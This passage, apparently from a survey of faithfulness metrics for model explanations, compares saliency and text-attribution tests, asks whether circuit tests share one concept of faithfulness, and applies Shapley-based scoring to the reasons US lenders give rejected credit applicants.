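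The last row compares two versions of the same test, one that replaces pixels with random colours and one that uses the average colour. The correlation between them was only 0.58 to 0.77. Each test was also inconsistent from one image to the next. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 if a test ranks the saliency methods identically on every image and 0 if its rankings are random. The highest value for any test was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. This inconsistency can lower the correlations between tests, so low correlations alone don't prove that the tests measure different properties.

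One result is harder to attribute to noise. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition got the best scores. An edge detector marks large plain areas as unimportant, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information. Its maps would be the same for any network, so a test that scores them highly is faulty, whatever its users mean by faithfulness. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they studied one network and that their results show only that such failures can happen.

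Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, measured how often a faithfulness test scores a real explanation above a random one, a share they call diagnosticity. They used three text datasets and two classifiers, BERT (a transformer) and a convolutional network, and made 8,000 pairs of explanations for each combination of dataset and classifier. One explanation in each pair came from an established method such as LIME or integrated gradients, and the other assigned random importance to every word.

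| Test | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity (does the probability rise as more important words are added?) | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation between importance and the effect of removal | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words to remove before the prediction flips | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word flips the prediction | 8.1% | 10.5% |

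Guessing would give 50%. The last test does far worse because removing one word rarely changes the prediction, so most pairs end in a tie.

These figures show that most of the tests can distinguish real explanations from random ones. They don't show how well the tests agree, because two tests that are each right on 75% of pairs could agree on anywhere from half of the pairs to all of them. For one review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME ranked first of four methods by the share of words needed to flip the prediction and last by sufficiency, while word omission did the reverse.

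The success rate also depends on how researchers calculate the score. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports a diagnosticity of only 0.394 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.349 for normalised sufficiency. The paper's replacements reached 0.529 and 0.462. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) applies the same idea to written explanations, using edited models to produce faithful and unfaithful explanations for comparison.

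Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three tests on five tabular datasets. They explained logistic regressions and small neural networks with three attribution methods, each with four baselines, and ranked the results by each test. They found little consensus. But in their list of the three best explanations for each dataset, two of the tests had the same top three in the same order on all five datasets. These were PGI and an ablation test, which perturbs features in order of importance and tracks the model's performance. The two diverged elsewhere in the rankings.

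The third test chose only 4 of those 15 explanations. It compares the overall shape of a method's explanations with those of the other methods and ranks the most typical one first, without altering any input. Barr and colleagues concede that this measures similarity and has no notion of faithfulness built in, so if most of the candidates are bad, a bad one will probably rank first.

They also damaged correct explanations on purpose. Because the exact attribution for a logistic regression is known, they could shuffle a growing share of the attributions among the inputs and check whether each test's score got steadily worse. Only the ablation test's score did. The similarity test's score barely changed until they had shuffled more than half of the attributions, and the PGI score did not move steadily in one direction.

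Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a test that rebuilds the model's predictions by adding up the effect that an explanation gives each feature. The test's scores correlated at 0.45 with the faithfulness correlation metric and at 0.43 with infidelity. When Selbæk and Hammer degraded explanations by known amounts, infidelity failed to detect that they had permuted one.

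Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *DocXEval*, using models that process a document's text, layout and image together. It covered 13 attribution methods, 17 metrics (not all of them for faithfulness), eight datasets and four models. AOPC, faithfulness correlation and sufficiency agreed strongly with one another, and sensitivity-n agreed moderately, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity did not agree with the others, and the researchers call both unreliable.

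Faulty tests therefore explain part of the disagreement, though Shanklin and colleagues' argument gives a different impression. A test that misses deliberate damage is a poor test of any claim. But measurement error cannot explain the reversals in the four-feature model, where every score is given exactly. Those reversals occur because the tests check different claims.

In the document study, agreement between metrics also did not follow the three groups. AOPC, faithfulness correlation and sufficiency agreed although each comes from a different group, but infidelity and faithfulness correlation, which share a group, did not. The last two may differ because this version of infidelity adds noise to the input, and so uses different altered inputs. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) likewise finds that the ranking of attribution methods by deletion and insertion is highly sensitive to what replaces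 the removed pixels. Shanklin and colleagues say that this choice can be part of the question or a source of error, depending on the setting and the method.

### How far the scheme reaches

Shanklin and colleagues limit their claim to tests that alter the input and keep the model fixed. They exclude ROAR, which retrains the network on altered images. They do not apply their conditions to circuits, so the following steps are an inference from their paper:

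1. Their scheme lets a test use the model only through two kinds of score, $s(x)$ on the original input and $s(x')$ on an altered one.
2. In a circuit test, the prompt stays the same and the researcher alters the network. As Miller and colleagues describe it, researchers ablate or resample activations to isolate the circuit, then measure whether the model can still do the task. Call the resulting score $s_C(x)$.
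3. In general, $s_C(x)$ is not the intact model's score on any input. If 1% of the edges carry activations from "The keys on the cabinet" and 99% carry activations from "The key on the cabinet", probably no prompt would put the intact network in that state.
4. The test therefore breaks the same condition as ROAR, since both intervene on the model itself. ROAR changes the weights, and the circuit test changes the activations.

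One exception is the film-review model, where $s_C(x)$ equals $s(x')$ because setting the unit for "funny" to zero has the same effect as deleting the word.

The scheme is even less able to test mechanistic faithfulness. Suppose two networks give the same score on every input, like the film-review classifier and its lookup-table copy. The scheme requires researchers to choose the comparisons without consulting the model's scores. Each assessment then uses only scores that the two networks share, and the final number depends only on the assessments. Any given explanation therefore gets the same faithfulness score for both networks on every admissible test, so no such test can detect that the explanation describes one network's procedure and misdescribes the other's.

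Shanklin and colleagues also describe a hypothetical dispute about the concept itself, in which one side calls an explanation faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it, and the other if removing it lowers the model's score. The first standard closely resembles mechanistic faithfulness, and the second is comprehensiveness. By this description, the divide between feature attribution and mechanistic interpretability looks more like two competing standards than one shared but unfinished concept.

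To keep a single concept, one could extend the scheme by counting ablation as a kind of altered input. A circuit's recovered performance would then fit into the third group, because it is measured by ablating everything outside the circuit, treating a high task score as favourable, and averaging the results over prompts. Subtracting the empty circuit's score and dividing by a fixed positive gap does not change the ranking of circuits.

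Madsen and colleagues already define faithfulness in this broader way. Their requirement that an explanation predict the effects of interventions applies to both input tokens and internal variables, so the two fields could share a definition and specify different interventions. The choice of interventions might even depend on the explanation's purpose, since an engineer editing a model needs predictions that a bank explaining a refusal does not.

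However, a shared formula doesn't settle which facts an explanation has to match. Shanklin and colleagues themselves note that rival conceptions of fairness also share a general description. The engineer and the bank can agree to use different tests, but two researchers who both want to know how a model reasons may still disagree about whether matching its outputs is evidence of its reasoning. The dispute over attention weights was partly a disagreement of this kind.

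Madsen and colleagues also need a second kind of faithfulness for explanations that contain words. They call an explanation causally faithful if it correctly describes an internal variable's role in producing the output, and semantically faithful if the label is right and the labelled variables account for enough of the prediction. If a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, an attribution could exactly predict the effect of changing that variable, but the label would still mislead readers.

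Once faulty tests are set aside, the tests for attributions and rationales are therefore well described as testing one unfinished concept. Circuit tests fit that description only if it is extended, which Shanklin and colleagues do not do. Mechanistic faithfulness is more naturally read as a separate concept.

### Letting the purpose choose the test

Shanklin and colleagues propose three sources for any details the general requirement leaves open: what the explanation is meant to explain, the rules that govern it, and the purposes it serves. They apply these to the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants. The official guidance requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but lenders do not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notices are supposed to discourage discrimination, show applicants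 where they fell short, and help them correct errors.

The Wells Fargo procedure described earlier names the factors with the largest Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for a notice of fixed length, this is equivalent to choosing the notice with the highest score on a variant of faithfulness correlation:

$$\operatorname{Corr}_{D}\left( s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N \cap D|}{k} \right)$$

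Here $N$ is the set of $k$ factors that the notice names, and $D$ is a random group of factors that the test sets to the reference profile's values. The draw gives most weight to groups that are very small or nearly complete. A notice scores well if groups containing more of its named factors also produce larger drops in the risk score. The bank's procedure therefore defines faithfulness, even if nobody intended it to.

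In the credit example described earlier, the Shapley values, in log-odds of default, are 3 for missed payments, 2.5 for recent credit inquiries, and 2 each for a short credit history and heavy credit use. The last two factors matter only together. A notice with two reasons therefore lists the missed payments and the inquiries, although correcting either interacting factor would remove their full joint effect of 4, which multiplies the odds of default by about 55. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

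Applying the test to three possible notices gives these results:

| Factors named | Average Shapley share | Test score | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, credit inquiries | 2.75 | 0.69 | 5.5 |
| Missed payments, short credit history | 2.5 | 0.60 | 7 |
| Short credit history, heavy credit use | 2 | 0.43 | 4 |

An alternative is to rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. That rule would produce the notice in the last row, because the two interacting factors have the largest individual effects. But an applicant who corrected both would gain the least, since the second correction has no effect after the first. Neither rule selects the middle notice, which is the most useful one for someone willing to correct two factors. Shanklin and colleagues add that individual effects credit neither factor when either one is enough to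 trigger a penalty, as with "great" and "love" in the film-review model.

The notice's purpose is a clearer guide to choosing the reference profile. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and one method in the official guidance compares an applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Both favour a reference profile that would only just be approved. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor, although it also permits closer references.

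Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the lending setting gives reasons for two different ways of handling interactions. Dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, while drawing attention to the most consequential factor helps the applicant. The purpose therefore narrows the choice of test but doesn't settle it. The lender is left to choose, has an interest in the answer, and could pick the test after seeing which notice each one produces.

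### Starting with a definition

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability researchers should have settled what their methods were for, and how to judge them, before building them. Researchers have proposed several faithfulness tests for saliency maps, but none covers everything that people mean by "faithfulness". A method can therefore pass some tests and fail others, and nobody can say whether it is faithful. Their checklist starts with a precise definition of the goal, followed by a claim that an experiment could refute and a test that matches the goal.

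They consider the objection that agreement might emerge from practice, as it did in deep learning, where useful methods came long before any theory. They answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions measurably improved, while explainability has no such signal. The convergence studies support them on this point. Without an agreed standard, researchers needed special cases, such as a model simple enough to have a known explanation, to show that a test was bad.

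Sarpong and Commey doubt that a single definition could settle such disputes. They argue that when two attribution methods disagree, asking which is correct is usually the wrong question, because each method is right relative to its own assumptions. Settling on one definition early also has drawbacks. For example, Madsen and colleagues' definition requires that the altered states occur in training, which would rule out most existing tests of ordinary language models.

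The two positions are closer than they seem, because Moshkovitz and colleagues want definitions that include the intended use and the people an explanation is for. On either view, a bank should decide what "principal reason" means before it scores any notice. It could mean the factor with the largest share of the gap, or the one whose correction would help most. Committing to a meaning in advance prevents the bank from switching to a more convenient test later.

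Moshkovitz and colleagues also propose testing the metric itself, by treating each automated score as a hypothesis about how well people will do a particular task and then checking it with those people. For credit notices, researchers could check whether applicants who receive higher-scoring notices find more of the errors in their records.
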